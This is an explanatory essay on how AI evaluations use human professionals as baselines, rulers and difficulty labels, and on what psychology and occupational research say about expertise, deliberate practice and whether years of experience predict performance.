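# What "expert-level" means when AI evaluations are calibrated against human professionals

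## How AI evaluations use human professionals, and what "expert-level" can mean

AI developers, government institutes and journalists call AI systems "expert-level" when their test results resemble those of skilled people. A company might announce that its model outscores people with doctorates. A public body might report that a model has finished work that would take a professional a whole day, or a task that usually requires ten years of experience. These claims compare the result of an AI evaluation with different things about people, such as their scores, the time they need or their experience, so the meaning of "expert" varies too.

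### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a test for an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task in its guide for software developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, as a single problem with specified inputs and a criterion for success. Each try at a task is an attempt, which Anthropic calls a "trial", and a scoring rule, or "grader", determines whether the attempt succeeded. The scoring rule may be code that checks whether a repaired program passes its tests, a person who reads the answer, or a second AI model that marks the answer against written criteria.

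AI systems give different answers on different runs, so evaluators often have a model attempt each task several times and report the share of attempts that succeed, called the success rate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, uses the usual calculation. The institute normally ran each task ten times, gave a model with three successes a score of 0.3 for that task, and then averaged the scores across tasks. An average of 50% can mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task half of the time. In the second case, the model has a 99.9% chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of solving it all ten times. One success is enough for someone hunting for a flaw in a program, while a customer-service system has to work every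 time. Evaluators cannot repeat this measurement on a single person, because someone who has solved a task cannot come to it fresh again.

Much testing now concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps, use tools such as a web browser, and decide their next action as they go. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which passes on instructions, runs the tools and returns the results. This software affects the score. AISI found that in late 2024 the best externally built software of this kind raised the average success rate on a set of software engineering problems by almost 40%. A claim about "the model" is therefore often about a model in a particular set-up. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, favours testing the whole system, though it concedes that this resembles calling a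 person more intelligent for having a calculator.

A success rate is hard to interpret on its own. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), raises the question of whether 10% is strong or poor and recommends human performance as one way to ground the number. A score of 10% is strong if professionals score 5%, but poor if schoolchildren score 95%. PhD holders scored only 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, so a model could beat them with a mark that would fail many school exams. Human results also protect against faulty tests. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises developers to suspect the task before the model. The task is much less likely to be at fault if a person has completed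 it under the same rules.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on an evaluation's tasks, which evaluators use to interpret AI scores. People who attempt the tasks to provide this baseline are called baseliners. Some comparisons between AI and professionals are made without a human baseline.

### Pass mark, ruler and label

People can serve an evaluation as a pass mark, as a ruler or as a label.

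To set a pass mark, evaluators give human baseliners the same tasks as the AI, combine their results into one figure, and check whether the AI scores above or below it. "The model scores above PhD holders" is a claim of this type. The figure depends on who took the test and on the aggregation rule, which is how the evaluators combine the results. If five baseliners score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 90%, their mean is 46%, their median is 40% and their highest score is 90%. A model that scores 60% therefore beats "the experts" by the mean or the median, but scores 30 percentage points below the best of them. Burnell and colleagues would rather report the percentage of people whom a system outperforms. They would also compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, without requiring specialist skill. A system could outperform 99% of such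 a sample on a medical task and still be unremarkable among doctors.

Some evaluations use human professionals as a ruler, by measuring or estimating how long a task takes a skilled person and treating that time as the task's length. An eight-hour task is one that takes a professional eight hours, though an AI agent may finish it in minutes. The non-profit evaluator METR uses this idea in its time horizon, which is the task length at which a statistical model predicts that an AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats the hours a software engineer needs as a more meaningful basis for comparison than a benchmark score, but adds that the engineers are a very specific sample and, like any other, a biased one. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber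 suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It calls such times inexact predictors, since AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard.

Labels require the least work from people. A difficulty label indicates how hard a task is for humans, and someone assigns it before any AI attempts the task. An experience label expresses that difficulty as the years of professional experience a person would typically need. AISI's top level for cyber tasks, for example, corresponds to at least ten years in the field. Labels are easy to produce because someone can assign them by judgement, without anyone attempting the task. For the same reason, a mistaken label can go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a pass mark that no baseliner can reach becomes obvious as soon as the results come in. A label also makes "expert-level" a property of the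 task, so a model that succeeds once in ten attempts has completed an expert-level task, even though it may be far less reliable on such tasks than experts are.

AISI uses all of these in the same report. It sets the threshold in biology and chemistry by the performance of PhD holders, measures software and cyber tasks by the hours an expert would need, and labels the difficulty of cyber tasks by years of experience. This is defensible because the purposes differ, but "expert" then means a doctor of biology in one chapter and a hypothetical security veteran in another, and a reader who applies a conclusion from one chapter to the other will be mistaken.

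### Five senses of "expert"

The psychologist Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, defines an expert as someone whom peers regard highly, whose judgements are unusually accurate, who works with skill and little wasted effort, who can deal with certain rare or tough cases, and who draws on extensive experience. These qualities often occur together, so one word is enough in ordinary conversation, but an evaluator who recruits people or grades tasks needs to distinguish them.

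An expert by credential holds a degree, licence or title, which an evaluator can check from a CV. Evaluators must still judge who qualifies. AISI's baseline for chemistry and biology, for example, included both PhD holders and "equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy.

Expertise can be defined by years of experience in an occupation, usually ten. Hoffman points out that time in a job is only a rough measure of time spent on the task in question. A manager with ten years in software, for example, may have written little code for five of them.

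An expert can be defined as someone whose measured performance on tasks that represent the field is consistently better than other people's. The psychologist Ericsson reserves the term "expert performance" for this sense in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*. This definition is easy to apply in chess, where masters almost always beat recreational players in tournaments, but many occupations have no comparable record of results.

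If expertise is defined by kind of task, an expert can do things that most practitioners cannot, whatever their average performance on routine work. Hoffman describes a project in which managers at American electric utilities identified staff whose knowledge the companies needed to keep. One criterion was skill with rare events, such as repairing a unit that fails about once in ten years.

An expert by job can hold a position and meet its demands without supervision. A claim that an AI system could replace a junior researcher uses "expert" in this sense. Jobs consist of many tasks, and Hoffman notes that each of the utility jobs would break down into many dozens. Someone who holds a job also has context, meaning prior knowledge of a particular project or workplace as distinct from general skill.

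### Two people who come apart

Margaret and Tomas are hypothetical computer security professionals. Margaret has a master's degree and fifteen years of experience and runs security at a hospital, but her results are mediocre whenever they are measured. Tomas left university early and has worked for only two years, but he wins competitions in which players break into deliberately weakened systems to retrieve a hidden string of text.

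Judged by credentials and years of experience, Margaret is the expert and Tomas is close to a beginner. Measured performance reverses that ranking if contest problems represent the field, which Margaret would dispute. Judged by the kind of task they can do, each has a claim to expertise. Tomas solves problems that their writers labelled as needing ten years' experience, while Margaret can restore an obsolete patient-records system after a break-in because she has done it twice. The label states what a person would typically need, so Tomas's inexperience doesn't contradict it. Margaret also holds a job that involves dealing with auditors, suppliers and frightened colleagues at three in the morning, and the contest results don't show whether Tomas could do it.

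Suppose an evaluator sets a hundred contest-style problems. People like Margaret solve 35 of them, people like Tomas solve 70, and an AI agent solves 50. Whether the agent is above or below the expert baseline depends on which group the evaluator recruited, and so on how the recruitment advertisement was worded. The choice of expert also affects how task length is measured. If a problem takes Margaret eight hours and Tomas two, the agent's success on it counts as eight-hour or two-hour work depending on whose time is used.

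Margaret's case is realistic. Ericsson says that people whose peers recognise them as experts are sometimes no better than novices at tasks central to their field. His examples include picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts. Hoffman observes that a person can become a journeyman, someone competent and reliable without supervision, and stay at that level. Tomas's trophies should also be treated with some caution, because Hoffman warns against judging proficiency from performance on a single task.

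Hoffman recommends combining at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: career interviews, professional achievements and licences, measures of performance on familiar tasks, analysis of whom colleagues turn to for help, and detailed study of a person's knowledge and strategies. An evaluator who recruits by doctorate alone uses only one. Interviewing whole departments to find forty baseliners would be expensive, but a short performance test at recruitment would probably identify most people like Margaret and cost much less.

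### The chain from score to claim

Even when the human professionals are well chosen, a score supports an expert-level claim only through a chain of inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take this idea from validity theory, the branch of psychological testing that studies when a test score justifies a conclusion. They write it as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. Broader inferences need more assumptions. Borrowing an image from the testing theorist Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

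Freiesleben and Zezulka examine inferences from a model's score to its performance on new data of the same kind, then on other tests, and then on the general task that the tests represent. An expert-level claim requires further assumptions because it compares the model with people. It assumes that the people tested represent experts, that the tasks represent those experts' work, that the conditions were fair, and that the result carries over to other tasks. These assumptions all bear on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after.

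A human baseline doesn't reliably represent experts if it has too few people, recruits whoever was easy to find, or selects them by a criterion, such as years of experience, that admits weak performers. Romero and colleagues criticize AI research for often drawing its human sample from graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state the number of human participants and the uncertainty around their scores, so readers can at least see when a baseline has only four people.

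Errors of coverage make an evaluation's tasks unrepresentative of real work. They occur when evaluators choose tasks that are easy to mark, remove the context that makes real work hard, or test only a small part of an occupation. According to the International Network's guidance, one cause is automatic scoring, which puts pressure on evaluators to test abilities that a machine can readily score instead of the ability they want to measure.

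A comparison between people and machines is unfair if their instructions, tools, time or motivation differ. Burnell and colleagues ask for both to get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Identical rules can still favour one side. For example, a ban on internet search is a bigger handicap for a chemist who looks everything up than for a model that learned the textbooks in training. Conditions can also favour the humans. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it does not always build custom software for them or give them as much computing time as they could use.

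Errors of generalisation break the last link, for example when a model has seen the answers in training, has become good at one style of test, or meets conditions at work that the test left out. Researchers can partly measure how well results hold up when the test changes, and the best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare computer-vision models. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when a team rebuilt the test with new photographs, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses benchmark scores to construct a price index for AI services, reports a similar result. Six of the nine benchmarks that its audit could test worked differently for models from different release years, which suggests that some models may have been exposed to the test material. The audit therefore recorded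 the step from score to capability as a failure. Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of 496 models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the paper notes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about levels.

Whether a model is "expert-level" depends on how its score compares with the human baseline. When models are retested on new photographs, their ranking can stay the same while the gap between each model and that baseline changes. People might do worse on the new photographs as well, in which case the comparison could still hold, but evaluators can find out only by giving people the new test too.

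## What research on expertise says about years of experience

Years of experience are the easiest sign of expertise to count, and people usually choose ten. That number comes from research on how long the world's best chess players and musicians had prepared, not on how well ordinary professionals perform after ten years in a job. Psychologists who studied ordinary professionals found that experience predicts performance much more weakly than most employers assume.

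### Where the ten-year figure comes from

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested three players whose strength ranged from novice to master. The players reproduced chess positions, first with the board in view and then from memory after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon used glances and pauses to work out which pieces each player saw as a group. The experiment concerned perception and memory and didn't measure how long it takes to become a master.

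The ten-year figure appears in *Skill in Chess*, another article the two men published in the same year. They observed that nobody had become a grandmaster with "less than about a decade's intense preparation". They also estimated that a master's knowledge of chess is about as large as an adult's vocabulary, which takes roughly as long to build.

Twenty years later, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) collected similar figures from other fields and argued that, as a general rule, people need at least ten years of intense preparation to perform at an international level. Ten years is a round lower limit, since the figures measure different intervals and most are longer. Chess players who learned the rules after the age of eleven took 11.7 years on average to reach international master status, while those who learned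 earlier took 16.5. Composers needed about twenty years from the start of their musical studies to their first outstanding piece. Leading scientists of the nineteenth century published their first work at about 25 and their greatest at about 35, but that interval leaves out the training before the first publication.

Even in chess, the ten-year rule has exceptions. Ericsson and colleagues noted that Bobby Fischer and Salo Flohr took about nine years, and Sergey Karjakin, who learned the game at five, became a grandmaster at twelve.

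A few prodigies don't weaken the ten-year rule much. Its bigger limitation is that all of this evidence comes from people who succeeded. Even if every grandmaster had prepared for ten years, it wouldn't follow that ten years of preparation makes a grandmaster. Many chess club members are still weak players after forty years. The research supports the claim that experts have usually had ten years of preparation, but using ten years as a test of expertise requires the converse, that people with ten years of preparation are usually experts.

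### Deliberate practice and time in a job

Ericsson and colleagues attributed expert performance to deliberate practice rather than to time alone. They defined deliberate practice as activity specially designed to improve a person's current level of performance. The learner concentrates on a task that suits what they already know, gets immediate feedback, and repeats the task or a similar one. In music, a teacher typically sets the exercises and the student does them alone between lessons.

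"The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance" (1993) contrasts deliberate practice with play, which people do for enjoyment, and with work, which they do for pay or another reward. Work is a poor way to learn because mistakes have serious consequences. An employee with a deadline has little reason to try a better method that might fail when a familiar one will do. Work also offers few chances to repeat the difficult part. A baseball batter may get only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but could get several hundred in the same time with a dedicated pitcher.

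People can work at a job for years and remain far below their potential. In an early twentieth-century study, typesetters with around ten years of experience improved by between 58% and 97% over twenty weeks after their employer introduced a bonus for higher output. Some of this was surely effort rather than skill, but the improvement was gradual, which suggests that they were also learning.

To test their theory, Ericsson and colleagues recruited thirty violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated 14 who might become international soloists, and ten of these took part as the "best" group. The professors also named a larger number of good students, and the researchers chose ten of them. The last ten, who would probably become teachers, came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they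 had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By age 18, the best students had accumulated an average of 7,410 hours, the good students 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420.

All thirty had played for at least ten years, and the groups had started at about the same age, around eight. A ten-year threshold would have put them all in the same category, even though their professors and competition juries could tell the groups apart. The difference between the groups may have come from how they had spent those years.

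The journalist Malcolm Gladwell later popularised a "10,000-hour rule", based on the average practice time of the best group of violinists by the age of 20. Someone who works forty hours a week for 48 weeks a year reaches 10,000 hours in a little over five years, not the ten years that people sometimes treat as equivalent. But few people spend eight hours a day in an office doing anything like the violinists' practice. The best two groups practised alone for about three and a half hours a day, in sessions that averaged 80 minutes, and took naps to recover.

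The violin result has not held up completely. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. Their interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, a precaution that Ericsson and colleagues did not report. The less accomplished students had again practised much less, averaging 4,558 hours by age 18. But the best students averaged 8,224 hours, fewer than the good students' 9,844. The theory predicts the opposite, though the difference was not statistically significant. Practice seems to separate serious violinists from less serious ones, but not to explain who becomes a soloist. All 39 had at least ten years of experience, so reaching that mark again did not distinguish the groups.

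### The Dreyfus stages

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, offered a rival account that puts less weight on hours of practice and more on how a skilled person sees a situation. They developed it around 1980 in work for the US Air Force, using examples such as pilots, drivers, chess players and second-language learners. In its best-known version, a learner passes through five stages.

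A novice follows rules regardless of circumstances, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also notices features of the situation that are hard to put into a rule, like the sound of the engine. A competent performer can no longer attend to everything, so they choose a goal and a plan, and feel responsible for the outcome. A proficient performer immediately sees what matters in a situation but still has to think about what to do. An expert also sees what to do, usually without deliberating.

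The stages have no fixed durations. The nursing researcher Patricia Benner, who applied them to hospital nurses in the 1980s, associated competence with two or three years in the same kind of work, but she did not claim that every nurse would reach the highest stage with more years. The Dreyfus brothers and Ericsson agree that years of experience do not guarantee expertise.

The Dreyfus brothers treat effortless action as the mark of an expert. Ericsson also sees a danger in it, because someone who acts automatically stops noticing what they could do better. Ericsson has the stronger argument about how to identify experts. The Dreyfus account describes how skilled action looks and feels, in a way most people recognise from learning to drive, but it gives no independent way to check that a fluent person is right, and a stockbroker can be fluent, confident and wrong for a whole career.

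### How much of the difference practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) pooled 88 studies, with 11,135 participants, that measured both accumulated deliberate practice and performance. They reported the result as variance explained, which is the square of the correlation between the two. This ranges from 0%, where knowing people's hours of practice would not help predict how they ranked, to 100%, where it would predict their ranking exactly.

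The same researchers later corrected their figures. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* that practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall: 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions.

The famous 1% figure rests on only seven results from 321 people, who were computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. In the original analysis, the correlation between deliberate practice and professional performance was 0.05 with a p-value of 0.62, which implies that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.25. It would be fairer to say that nobody has measured this effect well.

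The other percentages have a weakness too, because most participants estimated their past practice from memory. In studies that interviewed participants, practice explained 20% of the variance in performance. In studies where participants or a computer logged practice as it happened, it explained only 5%. People who have become very good at something may remember practicing more than they did.

In *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* (2016), a reply to a later analysis by some of the same critics, Ericsson objected that they had counted many activities that lack a teacher, a clear goal and immediate feedback. The objection is reasonable in principle, since his theory was about the kind of practice. But Hambrick and colleagues point out that he dismissed 87 of the 88 studies in the 2014 analysis, including several he had previously cited as support and some of his own. They also show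 that he sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowed performers to design it themselves, which makes his theory hard to test.

Practice can help everyone who does it and still explain only a low percentage of the differences between people. Suppose four typists all double their speed over five years. If the one who started slowest has also been typing the longest, experience and speed may be unrelated across the four. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training improves individuals, often massively, but dispute how much it explains of the differences between people. They cite a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, in which some players reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice and others needed more than 23,000. The evidence is weakest for using experience to judge whether one person is better than another.

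### Work experience and job performance

In an office, years in a job are much easier to measure than deliberate practice, and personnel psychologists have collected a great deal of data on them. *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance* (Quinones, Ford and Teachout, 2001), a US Air Force report on research that also appeared in a journal in 1995, combined 44 correlations from 25,911 people in jobs ranging from garment worker and mechanic to manager. The average correlation between experience and performance was 0.27 after correction for errors in measuring performance. Experience therefore explained about 7% of the variance in performance, compared with 1% for deliberate practice in professions, a figure that came from a far smaller sample.

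Quinones and colleagues then asked whether it matters how researchers measure experience. They distinguished time spent, amount done (for example, how many times a person has repaired a generator) and type of work. They also distinguished experience of a task, a job and an organisation. About four fifths of the studies measured experience by time.

Van Iddekinge, Arnold, Frieder and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, examined only the experience people had before joining an organisation, which is what an employer sees on a CV. Drawing on 81 independent samples, they found that even experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations had a correlation of just 0.07 with later performance.

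The table below converts each correlation into the chance that, of two randomly chosen people, the one with more experience also performs better. That chance would be 50% if experience and performance were unrelated. The conversion assumes that both follow a bell curve.

| Measure of experience | Source | Correlation with performance | Chance that the more experienced person performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
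| Amount, such as repetitions of a task | Quinones and colleagues | 0.43 | 64% |
| Any measure at the level of the task | Quinones and colleagues | 0.41 | 63% |
| Any measure at the level of the job | Quinones and colleagues | 0.27 | 59% |
| Time | Quinones and colleagues | 0.27 | 59% |
| Type of work | Quinones and colleagues | 0.21 | 57% |
| Any measure at the level of the organisation | Quinones and colleagues | 0.16 | 55% |
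| Relevant experience before hiring | Van Iddekinge and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% |

The two meta-analyses probably disagree for several reasons. Much of the experience in the older one was gained in the same job or organisation where researchers measured performance, so it included knowledge of particular machines, customers and colleagues, most of which is no longer useful when people change jobs. The older analysis also included counts of how often people had done specific tasks, which predict performance better than years of experience do.

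Selection probably widens the gap. Poor performers are more likely to leave or lose their jobs, so people who remain after ten years perform better partly because weaker colleagues have left. This raises the correlation between experience and performance among existing staff. Selection lowers the correlation among new recruits, because employers who usually require experience hire inexperienced applicants only if they are impressive in some other respect. The 0.07 figure may therefore understate how well experience would predict performance in a random group of applicants, but it is still the relevant figure for a recruiter who has already screened the applicants.

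The advantage of counting tasks should also be treated with some caution. Only about five of the 44 correlations used such counts, and those studies tended to look at narrow skills. In one, army mechanics reported how often they had repaired starters and generators and then took a hands-on repair test, so a correlation was to be expected. Quinones and colleagues also found that experience correlated more strongly with objective measures of performance (0.39) than with ratings by supervisors and others (0.24), so some of the advantage of task counts may come from the objective tests used alongside them. Even so, it makes sense that the number of generators a mechanic has fixed is a better predictor of whether they can fix one than their years of experience.

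### Doctors and programmers

Averages over many occupations can hide fields where experience helps a lot, but a 2005 review in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found little evidence that medicine is one of them. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai found 62 evaluations that related physicians' years in practice (or their age) to their knowledge, their adherence to standards of care or their patients' outcomes. In 32 of these, performance declined with experience on every measure. In another 13, it declined on some measures and showed no association on the rest. Thirteen found no association, two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two found any improvement that did not later reverse.

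The review does not prove that doctors get worse with experience. Most of the evaluations compared older and younger doctors at a single point in time, and the younger ones had learned the current guidelines at medical school. A doctor who qualified thirty years ago may still be as good as ever by the standards of their training. Relatively few of the evaluations looked at what happened to patients, and a test of guideline knowledge does not measure a doctor's skill at noticing that someone is sicker than they look. But the review gives patients very little reason to expect better care now from a doctor with more years in practice.

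Dieste, Aranda, Uyaguari and colleagues analysed ten experiments in *Empirical evaluation of the effects of experience on code quality and programmer productivity* (2017). Students and professionals wrote small programs, and years of programming in industry had no detectable effect on how well the programs worked or how much the participants got done. Programming experience gained in education did help, and so did familiarity with tools such as testing frameworks.

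The tasks were short exercises with nothing to maintain and no colleagues to consult, which is probably the setting where industrial experience helps least. A veteran might know which part of a large system will break when changed, but could not use that knowledge in a two-hour exercise. The result applies well to short, self-contained programming problems but less well to software engineering as a job.

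### When experience produces skill

Some people do become extremely good through experience. *The Expert Mind* (Ross, 2006) describes research on hunters whose skill at tracking animals rises steadily from childhood until their mid-thirties. This raises the question of why experience makes people better at tracking but not at choosing shares.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when expert intuition can be trusted in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, concluding that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for observable cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn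 those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

Firefighting offers reasonably regular patterns and prompt feedback, because fires obey physics and a commander soon finds out whether a floor has collapsed. Long-term political forecasting lacks the first condition, since the regularities are weak however long someone studies them. In medicine, feedback varies by specialty. An anaesthetist sees the effects of a decision within minutes, whereas a radiologist may never learn whether a diagnosis was correct. Over twenty years of practice, the anaesthetist therefore has more chances to learn from mistakes.

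Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

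The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar conclusion in 1992 by comparing occupations. He found that studies generally reported good judgement among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, and poor judgement among stockbrokers, parole officers, court judges and clinical psychologists. Nurses and physicians appeared in both groups. Shanteau argued that the tasks explained the differences. People become competent at judging things that change little, recur in similar form, can be broken into parts and provide feedback. They do badly when they have to predict human behaviour in unique cases without learning the outcome.

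Shanteau made this list after he knew which occupations did well, so his examples cannot independently test it. The meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues is closer to an independent test, because they predicted beforehand that practice would matter more in predictable activities. In their original figures, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. Kahneman, Klein and Shanteau would expect this pattern, although the activities also differed in other ways.

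Ten years of experience is therefore better evidence of skill in some jobs than in others, and in some it is almost no evidence at all. This can also differ between skills within a job. A recruiter quickly learns whether candidates accept an offer but almost never learns whether the rejected candidates would have been better, so ten years might make the recruiter better at persuading candidates but not at choosing them.

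### Identifying experts by their judgements

If years are unreliable, the natural alternative is to measure performance. This is straightforward when the right answers are known, but often they aren't. Nobody can look up the correct severity score for a patient or the correct grade for an essay. David Weiss and Shanteau proposed an index for such cases in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003). They reasoned that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and must also give the same case the same answer twice. The index divides the first ability by the absence of the second:

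index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Suppose three doctors rate how urgently three patients need treatment, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rate each patient twice from the same file, some weeks apart. Inconsistency is the variance of a doctor's two ratings of the same patient, averaged over the patients. Discrimination is the variance of the doctor's average ratings for the three patients, multiplied by two because each average combines two ratings.

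| Doctor | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20, 30 | 45, 55 | 70, 80 | 1,250 | 50 | 25 |
| Ben | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Carla | 49, 51 | 49, 51 | 49, 51 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Anna separates the patients clearly and changes her ratings only a little. Ben puts them in the same order on average, but his ratings of the same patient vary so much that his index is about what random numbers would produce. Carla is the most consistent but the least useful, because she gives every patient the same score. The index would rank them in this order regardless of their years of experience.

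Someone can score well on the index and still be consistently wrong. If Anna rated patients purely by age, she would discriminate well between them and repeat her ratings perfectly, so her score would be excellent. Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high score is necessary for expertise but doesn't guarantee it. A doctor who recognises a file and recalls the earlier rating can also get an inflated score. The index works best for ruling out people like Ben, who is probably not an expert at this task, whatever his job title.

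### Years as a proxy

People who know this research may still reasonably ask for years of experience, because the alternatives cost money. A former employer can confirm dates of employment in a phone call, but a good performance test takes time to design, and skilled people may refuse to take it. In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van Iddekinge said that employers should find better ways to measure experience rather than ignore it.

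Being easy to collect justifies using a measure only if it carries some information, and between two candidates who both have a relevant background, 52% is hardly better than a coin toss. Asking "How many times have you done this?" takes no longer than asking "How many years have you worked?", and on the evidence of Quinones and colleagues, the answer predicts performance better. It is harder to verify, and applicants will exaggerate, but a few follow-up questions about the most recent occasion would catch many of them.

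Years of experience help predict performance early in a career. A 1988 meta-analysis by McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter found that experience and performance were most closely related in groups with little experience on average. Van Iddekinge and colleagues likewise found that earlier experience predicts performance somewhat better when people have just started a new job, although few studies address this. Nearly all of this research covers people already working in the occupation, so it does not measure the obvious difference in skill between, for example, surgeons and members of the public. Requiring one or two years of experience is therefore a sensible way to exclude beginners. The case for requiring ten years instead of five is much weaker, because by five years most people have learned what they will pick up on the job without special effort.

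Rare events provide the best argument for long experience, because talent can't substitute for having seen one. But even ten years in a job doesn't guarantee that experience. If a type of equipment fails at random about once a decade at a given plant, an engineer who has worked there for two years has an 18% chance of having seen a failure. The chance rises to 63% after ten years and 86% after twenty. More than a third of engineers with ten years at such a plant would never have seen a failure, and only about a quarter would have seen more than one.

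Dealing with a rare failure once is weak training by the standards of either Ericsson or Kahneman and Klein, because the engineer gets no repetition and can't find out whether a different repair would have worked better. Airlines train pilots for engine failures in simulators instead of waiting for them to gain that experience over a career. In a simulator, a pilot can deal with several failures in an afternoon and hear straight away what they did wrong. Where no simulator exists, an employer who needs someone with experience of a rare failure can ask candidates whether they have dealt with one and what they did.

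## How occupational analysis measures the experience that work requires

Occupational analysts use task analysis to find out what a job involves, such as dealing with a rare equipment failure. They systematically describe the job's tasks and the knowledge and skill each one needs. Governments use the results to classify jobs and advise people on careers, and AI developers now use them to decide what to test.

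### Breaking a job into tasks

Most analyses start with a task inventory, a list of short statements such as "record a patient's progress" or "inspect wiring for faults". Analysts draft the statements from manuals, observation and interviews, then ask people in the job to rate them. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, collects ratings of importance (out of 5), frequency (out of 7) and relevance (the percentage of workers who say the task is part of their job). Importance ratings identify rare but critical tasks, such as a pilot's response to an engine fire, which would look negligible if only frequency were measured. Frequency ratings are still needed to show how much of a pilot's day goes on routine checks.

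An inventory lists what people do but shows little about what separates good work from bad. The psychologist John Flanagan addressed this with the critical incident technique, which he described in 1954 after wartime research on American aircrew. Analysts ask people who know the work to recall a specific occasion when someone's action clearly helped or harmed the outcome. They record what led up to it, what the person did and what happened next, then sort hundreds of these incidents into categories. A head nurse might say that a good nurse needs "attention to detail", but when asked for an incident, she might describe a colleague who noticed that two patients with the same surname had each other's charts. The incident is much more useful to a test designer. The technique favours memorable events, so it can miss the routine good work that prevents incidents.

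Experts can't always describe their own skill. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out the judgements they make without stating them. In one common form, an interviewer takes an expert through a single difficult case several times. They agree on a timeline and mark the points where the expert made a decision. Then they discuss what the expert noticed at each point, what they expected to happen and what a beginner would have missed. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. The nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but when researchers questioned them about particular babies, they identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

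Interviews like these take hours for each case, so no government could use them to describe every occupation. National databases rely on inventories and questionnaires instead. An inventory may list "assess the patient's condition" as a single line, whether the assessment requires only a thermometer reading or twenty years of experience observing newborns, so an AI evaluation built from such a database may miss the difference.

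### Who rates occupations in O*NET

O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose last edition appeared in 1991. Most of its ratings come from questionnaires that people in an occupation fill in, or from experts on that occupation. According to O*NET's *What's New?* release notes, such data covered 912 occupations in August 2026, and that month's release updated 208 of them. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, criticise the database for infrequent updates and small survey samples. They built tools that extract similar information from more than 155 million online job advertisements. Advertisements are more current, but they describe what employers ask for, which may be more than the work needs.

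The questionnaires also cover the education, related work experience and on-the-job training the occupation requires. The answers about experience range from "none" to "over 10 years". Analysts use them to place each occupation in a Job Zone, a group of occupations that need similar amounts of preparation.

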